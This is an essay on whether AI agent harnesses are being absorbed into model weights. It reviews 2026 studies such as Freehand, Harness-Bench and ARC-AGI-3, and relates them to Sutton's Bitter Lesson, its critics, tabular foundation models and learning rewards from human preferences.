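An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of finishing a 20-step task, and at 99.9% the chance is 98%. This assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Real agents can do better by noticing and repairing mistakes. An agent that errs on 5% of its steps but repairs four out of five errors has the same chance of finishing as one that errs on 1% and repairs none. Training a model to test its work can raise its accuracy per step or the share of errors it repairs, which writing a loop can't do by itself.

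With the next coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a person directed the work. The programming agent Devin let the model work on its own again, but its first version completed only about 15% of tasks in a test by the research group Answer.AI. When OpenAI tested o1-preview on SWE-bench's software problems in 2024, it used Agentless, an open-source scaffold written by other researchers, because it had not trained the model to run code or edit files.

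Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. It works in a terminal, where the model can run shell commands and read and write files. Users set rules for what the model may do, so they no longer have to approve every change. According to McAteer, the team designed it around the abilities they expected the next model to have, rather than those of the current one.

McAteer argues that models absorb parts of the harness into their weights and that engineers then delete those parts. The history fits this account but can't prove it, because harnesses and models improved together. McAteer quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, who said it was hard to pin down what caused the marked improvement in agents around Christmas 2025 because the harness, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed.

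### What developers removed

Several developers have described what they removed from their agents. Zunic writes in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses* that the first version of Browser Use, a tool that lets models operate websites, had thousands of lines of code that extracted and numbered the elements of a page and wrapped actions such as clicking in functions. The new version is a file of instructions and some Python helpers. The model controls the browser directly through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the browser's own command interface, and writes any missing functions itself.

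*Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, makes a similar change. Most web agents receive a picture or description of the current page and predict one action at a time, such as the next click. Webwright gives the model a terminal, where it writes programs that open browser sessions and explore the site. The harness has about 1,000 lines, and each task produces a reusable program. According to Microsoft, step-by-step harnesses were useful while models had limited ability to reason, write code and recover from errors.

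These accounts contain more evidence about the amount of code than about success rates. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* describes a harness that its developer rebuilds from scratch every few months to find out which parts are no longer needed. The latest version kept only a tool for running commands in Bash, a common shell, and a viewer for images and other media. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, so the special tools had stopped helping but had not been doing much harm.

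*Why AI Agent Reliability Depends More on the Harness Than the Model* reports that the software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, after which accuracy rose from 80% to 100%. This is weak evidence because the test had only five queries, so the agent got just one more right. The article also reports that another company, Manus, rebuilt its agent four times and gained most from removing user-facing features, though it also added new components, such as a way to condense long conversations.

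The May 2026 blog post *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* predicted that the next generation of models would make almost all harness code unnecessary, and that teams that treated their harness as a permanent product would "spend a year ripping it out". None of these accounts is a controlled test of that forecast. Developers whose agents got worse after they removed a tool probably put it back and had less reason to write about it.

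### Freehand

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Freehand*. They argue that the decisions built into a harness are a "crutch" for weaker models and a "cage" for the strongest ones, because developers make them before anyone knows the task. Common examples are a prescribed workflow, a fixed time limit for commands, and automatic compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary once it reaches a set length.

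Even designs that aim to be minimal include such decisions. *Harness Engineering* (2026) drew on the source code of eleven coding agents to write a "minimum viable harness" of about 90 lines. The harness has four tools, a fixed limit of 120 seconds per command, and compaction at a set length.

Freehand leaves these choices to the model and supplies three things:

- **A shell.** The only tool runs Bash commands. The model sets the time limit for each command.
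- **A memory.** The model can edit the record of its own conversation, for instance by deleting a long error log once it has fixed the error. Automatic compaction is off unless the user turns it on.
- **A meter.** After every turn, the model sees how long the conversation has become, how much text it has used, what this has cost and how much time has passed.

Freehand's prompt has about 200 words, or 350 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and describes the setting without prescribing a procedure. *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex starts with about 15,100 tokens of fixed text and 23 tools, and Claude Code with about 8,500 tokens and 22 tools. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives about 11,400 tokens for Codex and 12,800 for Claude Code, perhaps because it measured other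 versions. By either count, both texts are more than 20 times as long as Freehand's.

Zeng and colleagues compared Freehand with the harness that each model's maker supplies, testing GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon on five benchmarks of work in terminals, science, office software and business processes. Freehand scored higher in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. In a timed rerun, the other harnesses took 17 to 62% longer. Faisal reports that the widest margin was on OSWorld 2.1, where agents operate a computer desktop. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% in Freehand at $3.96 per task, compared with 68.3% in Codex at $14.94.

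Freehand, which leaves decisions to the model, also beat a harness that had Bash as its only tool but kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits. The number of tools therefore doesn't explain Freehand's whole advantage.

With weaker models the result reversed, and the makers' own harnesses beat Freehand. *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026), a secondhand summary, puts the gap at 5 to 7 points. This reversal is the study's best evidence that stronger models no longer need the instructions, because a harness that was simply better designed should have helped weak models too.

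A small outside test only partly supported this. For *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) wrote two harnesses, one with a fixed workflow and one modelled on Freehand, and ran eight tasks twice on each of two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Model | Harness | Tasks passed | Average seconds | Cost of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Fixed workflow | 14 of 16 | 15.4 | $0.190 |
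| Haiku 5.5 | Modelled on Freehand | 16 of 16 | 10.6 | $0.141 |
| Opus 5.5 | Fixed workflow | 15 of 16 | 22.2 | $0.774 |
| Opus 5.5 | Modelled on Freehand | 16 of 16 | 14.3 | $0.584 |

The weaker model also did better with the minimal harness. But all three failures came from one task, a 35-second build that Alfred and Bob included because their fixed harness stopped every command after 20 seconds. Both models spent 8 to 10 turns struggling with that limit. When they could set the limit themselves, they chose a longer one and finished in three turns. The other seven tasks were easy enough that both models passed them every time, so they could not show whether a weaker model needs guidance.

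Zeng and colleagues designed the harness they tested, and benchmark scores leave out some of what a commercial harness does. VibeTested's *Freehand (Microsoft)* (2026) notes that Freehand's instructions include a warning that it has no sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage a command can do, and no step where the user approves a command. Any command runs with the user's permissions. Making a model stronger does not determine what its user wants to allow.

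### The same model in different harnesses

If strong models had absorbed everything useful in a harness, they would score about the same in every harness. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness-Bench* with 106 tasks, such as repairing code and preparing reports from spreadsheets. They ran eight models in each of six harnesses, once per task. A run's score is its completion score multiplied by a rating of how well the agent worked, and a security violation reduces it to zero.

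Average scores across all eight models ranged from 52.4 for the OpenClaw harness to 76.2 for NanoBot, a gap of 23.8 points. McAteer and others have misread this as the range for a single model. NanoBot is a lightweight harness with a small core loop, so the most elaborate design did not score best. Yao and colleagues also found that the stronger models varied less from one harness to another, which fits the reversal in the Freehand study. The gap does not depend on the quality ratings, which came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the completion scores alone differ by 21.6 points.

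Three other studies did hold the model fixed. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested agents on everyday digital work, such as looking things up and preparing documents. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) ran 80 private programming tasks, first in a kit from each model's maker and then in deepagents, a neutral harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared fuller coding harnesses with the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The table shows the lowest and highest scores for each model.

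| Study | Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EverydayBench* | GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.0 (Qwen Code) | 32.5 (Codex) |
| *EverydayBench* | GPT-6 Sol | 32.5 (Qwen Code) | 39.0 (Codex) |
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8 (Anthropic's kit) | 50.0 (deepagents) |
| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | 54.4 (deepagents) | 55.6 (OpenAI's kit) |
| *Beyond the Model* | Qwen3.7-Max | 42.9 (mini-SWE-agent) | 51.7 (OpenCode) |
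| *Beyond the Model* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.1 (mini-SWE-agent) | 52.5 (OpenCode) |

GPT-5.6 Luna passed two and a half times as many tasks in Codex as in Qwen Code, a gap of 19.5 points. For the stronger GPT-6 Sol, the gap was only 6.5 points, although Codex ran at a higher reasoning effort in that comparison. Arjmandi found no average advantage for the model makers' own harnesses, with margins of error of several points in both directions. In *Beyond the Model*, the minimal harness lost by 7 to 9 points, which is evidence against the trend toward deleting harness structure. Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro may still benefit from that structure.

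Some differences between harnesses are due to chance. *MultiVerse* (2026) compared harnesses that people use in practice with a bare one and found an average difference of −0.05 percentage points, though some pairings of model and harness gained or lost a lot. The same model had a different outcome on the same task in 24.7% of cases when the harness changed, and in 21.7% when the same harness was run again. A single run per task, as in Harness-Bench, can't show whether a difference on any one task comes from the harness or from chance, but chance largely cancels out in an average over hundreds of runs.

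Harnesses with similar success rates can also differ in token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points across harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent effect of a harness on a top model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, built a deliberately plain standard harness so that every model would face the same conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but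 not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and condensing old material instead of dropping it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then adopted a second setup along these lines, called the Provider Adapter, and measured the effect itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

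| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter, % |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed little extra reasoning effort to do well. In the standard harness, its result depended heavily on effort, probably because it had to work out the game again after each move. The adapter restores the conditions under which OpenAI trains its models and runs them in its own products, and it contains no advice about how to play.

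This complicates the argument for leaving memory to the model, because the standard harness also lets the model decide what to write down, yet it gives a worse result than Freehand. The difference is that Freehand keeps the conversation until the model removes something, whereas the standard harness discards any reasoning the model hasn't put in its notes.

In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and Thomas gave the model even more control. Their agent works in a running Python session where it can look up its whole history, and it can rewrite its own prompts, skills and memory during a task. They report that it scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5.

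Stronger models have closed a little of the gap on the standard setup. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that setup and 100% with the adapted one, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels each with its harness.

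## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table answers the same four questions for each of the six cases.

| Case | Designed by hand | What replaced it | What made this possible | What people still designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | Formulas for features such as SIFT and HOG | Filters trained on labelled photographs | ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images, GPUs, better training methods | Layers, filter sizes, altered copies of the training images |
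| Network architectures | The number, kind and connections of layers | In part, networks that a program found by search | Cheap trials on small images, with accuracy as the score | The search space, the training recipe and most later architectures |
| Object detection and 3D reconstruction | Region proposals, duplicate removal, matching, geometry | Transformers that output boxes, or cameras and depth, in one pass | Large labelled datasets, some with labels from the older programs | Matching costs, and bundle adjustment where accuracy matters |
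| Chess evaluation | Weighted terms for pieces, king safety and so on | A small neural network | Billions of positions that engines had scored, and fast test games | The search and the network's inputs |
| Agent programs | Prompts, tools and control code | Code that a language model wrote and a benchmark selected | Models that program well, and tasks that a computer can score | The search procedure, the tasks and the starting programs |
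| Agent instructions | Workflows, selection strategies, fixed limits | Behaviour that training gave the model | Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Tools, permissions and memory |

The hand-written part disappeared completely only in object recognition and chess evaluation. Architecture search automated some design choices, but people still make the rest. In 3D reconstruction, the old hand-written steps still make the new networks more accurate. For agents, the outcome depends on the model and the task.

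### Sutton's argument from falling computing costs

Sutton (2019) gave the best-known explanation in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that take advantage of computing power are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

His reason is that the price of computing has fallen exponentially. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now. If that were true, almost the only way to get a better result would be to build in more knowledge of the problem. Suppose the price halves every two years. By the end of a three-year project, the same money buys almost three times as much computing, so a hand-made feature may still be the better choice. After 20 years it buys 1,024 times as much, and unlike a hand-made feature, a method that improves with computing can use all of it.

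Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows. He accepts that people could combine them with built-in knowledge, but thinks the two approaches conflict in practice. Time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates programs in ways that make them less able to use extra computing power.

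The first example in Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching very deeply. Its win dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. But Michael Nielsen points out in some rough notes on the essay that Deep Blue contained a great deal of such understanding. It examined roughly 200 million positions per second and scored them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature, which was critical in the second game of the match, gave a rook about half the credit for an open column when the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997.

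Speech recognition took several decades to change. In the 1970s, the US military research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in which some teams programmed in what they knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. Their programs estimated from recordings which sounds each state produces and which state tends to come next. The statistical programs won, and statistics gradually came to dominate language processing as a whole. The speech researcher Frederick Jelinek remarked that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist, as Rogers (2026) recalls in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. Deep learning later reduced the built-in knowledge further, using more computing and much larger training sets.

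Sutton wrote that computer vision researchers had discarded SIFT and that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. The Vision Transformer soon removed most of the convolution too, which supports his argument. But SIFT was still the standard choice in 2026 for matching points between photographs in 3D reconstruction, so his statement is true of recognising objects but not of measuring camera positions.

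Nielsen also objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. In these cases it seems to have meant a couple of decades. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation could read digits by 1989 and beat hand-designed features on varied photographs in 2012. NeuroChess tried a learned evaluation in 1995, and Stockfish adopted one in 2020. With a wait that long, someone who had to ship a pedestrian detector in 2006 was right to use HOG.

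The argument is weakest where people already have an exact description of the problem. Nielsen quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who thinks the lesson applies more where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Rezende credits built-in knowledge, such as symmetries, for rapid progress in protein folding and in simulations of particle physics. 3D reconstruction fits this view because the geometry of cameras is known exactly, whereas nobody has an exact formula for what a dog looks like.

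### Clune's extension to AI design

In *AI-GAs*, short for "AI-generating algorithms", Clune (2019) expected AI research itself to follow the same pattern. In his account, researchers first try to program a whole system. When that proves too hard, they write some components by hand and let learning combine them, as with HOG and a linear classifier. Once they have enough data and computing power, they let learning produce the whole system, which often performs better and adapts more easily to new problems. Clune proposed that programs should likewise learn network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments.

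Clune contrasted this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then combine them. His partial list includes dozens of blocks, from convolution to curriculum learning. He argued that combining them would be extremely hard, because a block that works well with some others may fail with the rest, and research groups are seldom organised for a project of that size. An automatic method could use extra computing power as soon as it became available. Darwinian evolution also shows that a simple process can produce intelligence, though Clune acknowledged that it needed an unfathomable amount of computation.

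Clune thought the automatic route was more likely to reach general AI first, but he had "high uncertainty" about this. He expected manual design to give more useful systems in the near and middle term, as hand-designed features like HOG and SIFT did before 2012.

Architecture design has the longest record of any part of Clune's programme, and so far it has not gone the way he expected. In 2019, he could point to a network found by search that held the best result on ImageNet, and he predicted that search would replace hand design over the coming "years and decades". Yet DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, two prominent vision models of 2025, use an architecture that people designed. The prediction may still come true, since decades have not passed, but the 2019 ImageNet result was weaker evidence for it than it seemed. Clune later co-wrote the Meta Agent Search paper, which extended the argument to agents.

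### Whether human design disappears or moves

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, arguing in *A Better Lesson* that human work had moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks around the idea that an object can appear anywhere in an image. They also choose the architecture and training procedure for each problem, and they collect and label the data. His example is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network had not learned to recognise a colour under changing light. Brooks argued that collecting images to teach the network to do so would build in knowledge just as much as writing a colour-correcting stage by hand.

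The last column of the table supports Brooks, since people kept designing something in every case. But each design also became useful for more tasks. HOG needed different settings for cats and for cars, whereas DINOv3 serves as a starting point for object detection, 3D reconstruction and medical imaging. Brooks wanted to count the total human effort behind a system, and on that measure it matters how many tasks share the effort.

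Brooks also predicted that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation if it had to learn that objects can appear anywhere. The Vision Transformer, which has few built-in assumptions about images, is a partial test of this prediction. It needed far more images than ImageNet contains to show its advantage. But training it took much less computation than training a large residual network, although the training schedules differed.

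Brooks had a better case on cost. He noted that single chips were improving more slowly and that only very large companies could afford to train many of the newest networks. Much of the growth in computing since AlexNet has come from using more chips at once. AlexNet trained on two GPUs, while AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games. Sutton's argument still works for those who can afford this, but others depend on them to publish trained networks.

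### Whose knowledge language models use

Rogers also pointed out that Sutton warned against building researchers' own knowledge into a system but did not discuss the knowledge in its training data. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so in Rogers's view their success may be evidence for the value of human knowledge as much as for computing power. Chess and Go are poor guides here because a game-playing program can generate as much data as it needs, choose which positions to practise, and rely on the result of every game. Text has to be written by someone, and its quality depends on the writer's reasons for writing. A model can generate more examples of what a summary looks like, but it cannot generate the facts that belong in one.

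Rogers also compares selecting training data to the old practice of writing language rules by hand. Instead of writing hundreds of rules, developers now choose hundreds of examples of each pattern, often with particular benchmarks in mind. These examples cover the common patterns well but miss rare ones, and nobody knows which rare ones are missing.

Other learned systems also first learned from hand-made ones. COLMAP calculated part of the training data for VGGT-Ω, and Stockfish's first network learned from scores that the hand-written evaluation had produced with a deep search. In chess this dependence was temporary, since AlphaZero learned without human games. The cases differ in what a program can check. The rules of chess determine who won, and tests show whether code works, so a model can learn from its own attempts in these areas. For facts about the world or how people like to be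 addressed, it needs people to supply the answer, and here Rogers's objection is strong.

In a September 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton was undecided about language models. He said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to overtake them, which would be another instance of his lesson. When Patel asked why such learning could not begin with a language model, Sutton replied that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and then added the scalable method, but in practice they had become locked into the human-knowledge approach.

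OpenAI's o3 is some evidence for Patel's side, because it is a language model that learned to test its own programs through reinforcement learning. Sutton might not accept the example, because in the same interview he distinguished mathematics, where a computer can work out the consequences, from the physical world, where a system has to learn how the world responds. He also described the bitter lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that need not apply to the next 70 years.

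### Tables, where hand-made features lasted longer

Deep learning took much longer to succeed on tabular data, such as tables of patients or customers, which is common in business and medicine. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared methods on 45 tabular datasets, with at most 10,000 training rows in the main tests, and tried about 400 settings of each method on each dataset. Methods based on decision trees performed best regardless of how many settings were tried, and usually trained faster.

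A decision tree asks a series of questions about single columns, such as whether the patient is over 65, and gives a prediction at the end of each path. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. This suits tables for two reasons that Grinsztajn and colleagues tested:

- **Abrupt changes.** A discount that starts at age 65 takes one question in a tree, but an ordinary neural network tends to learn a gradual curve. When the researchers smoothed out such jumps in the training data, the trees became much less accurate and the networks hardly changed, so the networks had not been learning the jumps in the first place.
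- **Useless columns.** Up to half the columns could go with little effect on boosted trees. A tree can ignore a column by never asking about it. An ordinary network starts by mixing all the columns together and has to learn to separate them again.

Convolutional networks had also relied on neighbouring pixels belonging together, but table columns such as age, income and postcode have no similar spatial structure. Because columns differ from table to table, a network could not learn features on one large collection and reuse them elsewhere, the way R-CNN reused features learned on ImageNet.

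TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), avoids this problem. It is a transformer trained in advance on a very large number of artificial, program-generated tables. Given a new table, it takes in the rows with known answers alongside the rows to be predicted and outputs its predictions without further training. The first version handled 1,000 rows. Version 3 handles a million, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from Prior Labs, which develops the model.

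Progress since then has been fast. *TabArena*, a benchmark launched in 2025, initially found that boosted trees were still strong and that pretrained models like TabPFN did best on small tables. *TabICLv2* (2026), which Varoquaux co-wrote four years after the study that favoured trees, reports that deep networks can now match or beat boosted trees on tables of up to 100,000 rows. In September 2026, TabPFN-3.5 led the TabArena ranking, and every other method in the top ten was either a pretrained model or a highly optimised system that automatically combines models.

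The older methods are still competitive when the test data differ from the training data. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a benchmark for such cases, for example predicting outcomes at a hospital that does not appear in the training data, or at a later date. Prior Labs found that carefully tuned ordinary neural networks, trained separately on each table, still did best on these tasks and on very large tables. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on these two kinds of task when the tables had at most 100,000 rows. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that the boosted-tree program XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792 on two large collections of hospital records, against 0.792 and 0.759 for the previous version, TabPFN-3. On a small diabetes dataset, TabPFN-3 scored higher, 0.842 against 0.828.

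Hand-made features are also losing value on small tables. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 26 standard transformations with successive models on 13 datasets of about 750 to 1,500 rows. The best transformation typically added 1.21 percentage points to the first TabPFN's classification score, but only 0.25 to version 3's. These figures overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best transformation after seeing the test results. The typical transformation did not help any version.

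Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026) found much larger benefits with *TabPrep*, a program that generates features. It combines columns arithmetically, for example dividing debt by income, and compares numbers with group averages, for example a salary with the average for that occupation. It also treats some numbers as codes, because postcodes with similar numbers need not have similar residents. Adding these features to four kinds of model beat the previous best result on 24 of TabArena's 51 datasets, or 19 when two newer models were included in the comparison. The gains were largest on tables of 10,000 to 100,000 rows, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

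The two studies agree more than they seem to. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section, TabPrep cut TabPFN-2.5's error from 1.134 to 1.030. TabPFN-3 had an error of 1.008 without added features and 1.022 with them, so the newer model had apparently learned to find most of the same patterns by itself. Adding rows from a related wing experiment still helped TabPFN, because the rows contained new information rather than a rearrangement of the existing data.

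Some of the feature design is now built into TabPFN. Version 3.5 ranks each value within its column, so incomes and their logarithms get the same ranks, much as SIFT gives the same numbers for dim and bright versions of a photograph. Its developers also adjusted the generator of artificial tables to produce more columns with many categories and more grouped data, both of which earlier versions handled poorly.

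### When learning replaced hand design

Learned parts replaced hand-designed ones where researchers had very many examples or could easily generate them. Zeiler and Fergus's network did well on the small Caltech-101 collection only after they had trained it on ImageNet. Chess engines can play millions of games, and a program can produce unlimited artificial tables. Where examples were scarce, as with tabular data before TabPFN, the hand-made assumptions in older methods helped more than a network's flexibility.

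They also needed a clear score, which a labelled image or a finished game provides. The score has to reward progress as well as final success. Clune gives the example of trying to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests. All of them would score zero, so selection would have no basis for choosing among them. A score can also mislead. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents.

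The third requirement was a general method that could turn more computing into better results. The Fisher vector systems of 2012 had the same training images as AlexNet, but their descriptors were fixed, so extra training could not improve those descriptors. Architecture search had plenty of trials and a clear score, but it failed to meet the third requirement because people had already kept most of the bad networks out of the search space, so more searching could gain very little.

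Even where all three hold, a hand-written part can survive if it does something that a single pass through a network does badly. Stockfish's developers have nearly unlimited data and an exact score, yet they still write its search by hand. DeepMind's transformer, playing with almost no search, was far weaker than Stockfish. Search works out the consequences of moves in the position on the board, which a network without search has to estimate from what it learned from other positions.

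### Whether agents meet the conditions

Programming is the job best suited to learned methods. Tests show whether code works, a computer can run them as often as needed, and training larger models for longer has made them better at programming. Success in most other jobs is harder to measure. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) accepts that it makes sense to train a model once to use common tools such as browsers and terminals, but argues that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company or situation, which models have no robust and efficient way to learn.

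Harness search has far fewer examples than training does, so it can miss small improvements. With 20 held-out games, Lehmann and Vahdati could reliably detect only gains of about 6.5 points or more out of 100. With 100,000 games, Stockfish's developers could measure a change of about a third of a percentage point in the expected score.

It is also unclear whether harness search makes good use of extra computing. On terminal tasks, retrying was a better use of the budget than improving a shared harness. But Meta-Harness gained from reading full records of earlier attempts, so the method may improve as the models that read those records get better.

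### Readable code and trained weights

Harness search and training replace hand design in different ways, and only training closely resembles the move from HOG to convolutional networks. Training calculates which way to adjust each weight, while harness search tries variants and keeps the best, as Dalal and Triggs did with HOG. The search automates the designer's work but still produces a designed program.

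Sutton's argument could cover both, since he counts search as a general method alongside learning. But a search led by a language model draws on what people have written about programming, so Rogers's question about whose knowledge it uses applies here too. Meta Agent Search also started from patterns that people had designed.

A harness is easier to correct than AlexNet's weights because its code is readable. Kim and colleagues, for example, traced some wrong answers to a single rule in a harness, which a programmer could fix in a minute. A harness can also move to another model, as the mathematics harness from Meta-Harness did. But code contains only steps that its author, human or machine, could spell out. AlexNet's later layers were valuable because they detected patterns for which no one had managed to write a formula.

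o3's habit of testing its programs is a closer parallel to those layers, because it came from training and nobody wrote the procedure. The evidence for the parallel is less direct than it was in vision, though. The comparison of R-CNN with the Amsterdam system isolated the features, whereas OpenAI changed the model and the strategy together. The Freehand study comes nearer to a controlled test, since it compared harnesses on the same models.

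Some of what a harness does can't move into the model's weights. Permissions depend on what each user wants to allow, and a model can't learn during training about a file that someone will create next week. On ARC-AGI-3, training could perhaps teach GPT-6 Astra to take better notes, but it couldn't restore the reasoning that the standard harness deletes.

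## What the pattern implies for the design of AI systems

As learned components replaced hand-designed ones in these systems, the designers' work moved to collecting examples, choosing a measure of error, writing tests and, for agents, setting permissions. Mistakes in this work can be harder to notice than a bad formula because they show up only in what the system has learned.

### Learning the objective from human comparisons

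Even the objective can be partly learned. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward. A game's score can serve as one, but nobody has a good formula for how well a robot scrambles an egg, and a rough formula may reward behaviour that nobody wants. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written reward with one learned from people's judgements:

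1. An agent, such as a simulated robot, acts while the program records it.
2. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one.
3. A neural network, called a reward model, learns to assign rewards that predict these choices.
4. The agent trains to earn more of the predicted reward, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first clip is:

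P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, P is about 0.73. If the person picks the second clip, the error is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.3, and training moves the two totals closer together. Elo ratings use the same kind of formula.

Agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well on a set of simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed. In Qbert, the agent never learned to pass the first level from human comparisons, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method was most useful where no reward formula existed. For example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

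People still designed a good deal. Christiano and colleagues chose the length of the clips, assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, and wrote one or two sentences telling the judges what to look for. These instructions mattered. For a four-legged robot, asking judges to prefer clips in which it stood upright apparently worked better than a hand-written bonus for standing upright.

Developers have used human feedback to train chatbots, including ChatGPT in 2022. For programming, they also use tests, as OpenAI did with o3. But Weng (2026) points out in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* that the tests used in training rarely measure whether code will be easy to maintain or will work with older versions. Someone has to notice these gaps and find a way to measure what the tests miss.

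### What developers still write in 2026

According to Weng, the main programming agents now share much the same core, a model that works in a loop with tools for reading and editing files, running commands, searching the web and starting other agents. Open-source harnesses still differ in other ways. Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, compares the minimal Pi with OpenCode, which uses one server for several kinds of client; Hermes, which stores new skills in its memory; and OpenClaw, which connects to more than 30 chat channels. Many of these differences concern what users want, so a better model would not remove them.

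Developers' additions for their own projects are often short. *Fragments* (2026), notes from a software developers' retreat on Martin Fowler's website, mentions a participant who keeps the agent instruction file under 200 lines because models attend to only part of a long text. The notes also describe growing interest in automatic checks on an agent's work. *Harness Engineering*, an article on the same website (not the study of eleven coding agents with the same title), discusses an OpenAI team that banned hand-typed code. After five months, the team had a product with more than a million lines of code, and its engineers had put their effort into the harness. The article concludes that a good harness should direct people's attention to where it matters most.

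### How far people can inspect each kind of design

Each number in a HOG descriptor has a meaning its designers chose in advance. A learned filter has no predefined meaning, so researchers interpret it after training, for example by looking at pictures of the patterns that activate it.

| Design | What a person can examine | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| HOG descriptor | The formula behind every number | Whether these are the right things to measure |
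| Learned feature | Weights, and patterns that cause strong outputs | Which property of those patterns matters |
| Harness found by search | Code and prompts | How the model will respond to them |
| Behaviour absorbed in training | The model's outputs | When the behaviour will occur |

Hu and colleagues gave readability as one reason to search for agents in code, arguing that it makes debugging easier and improves safety. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. Its automatic search produced a harness with a short rule, readable by any programmer, that stops an agent from sending the same message to the same person twice.

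Some searches produce even shorter results. *Building the Harness Automatically* (Heldt, 2026) describes an agent that practised finding the best input to an unknown function in a limited number of tries (black-box optimisation). The agent wrote and tested many programs, then condensed what it had learned into 197 words of instructions. These instructions cut Gemini Flash's regret, the gap between its best result and the best possible one, by 48%, and also helped Claude Sonnet. However, a second full run produced a different program and a different text that worked about as well. A reader can therefore understand every instruction and still not know which ones caused the improvement.

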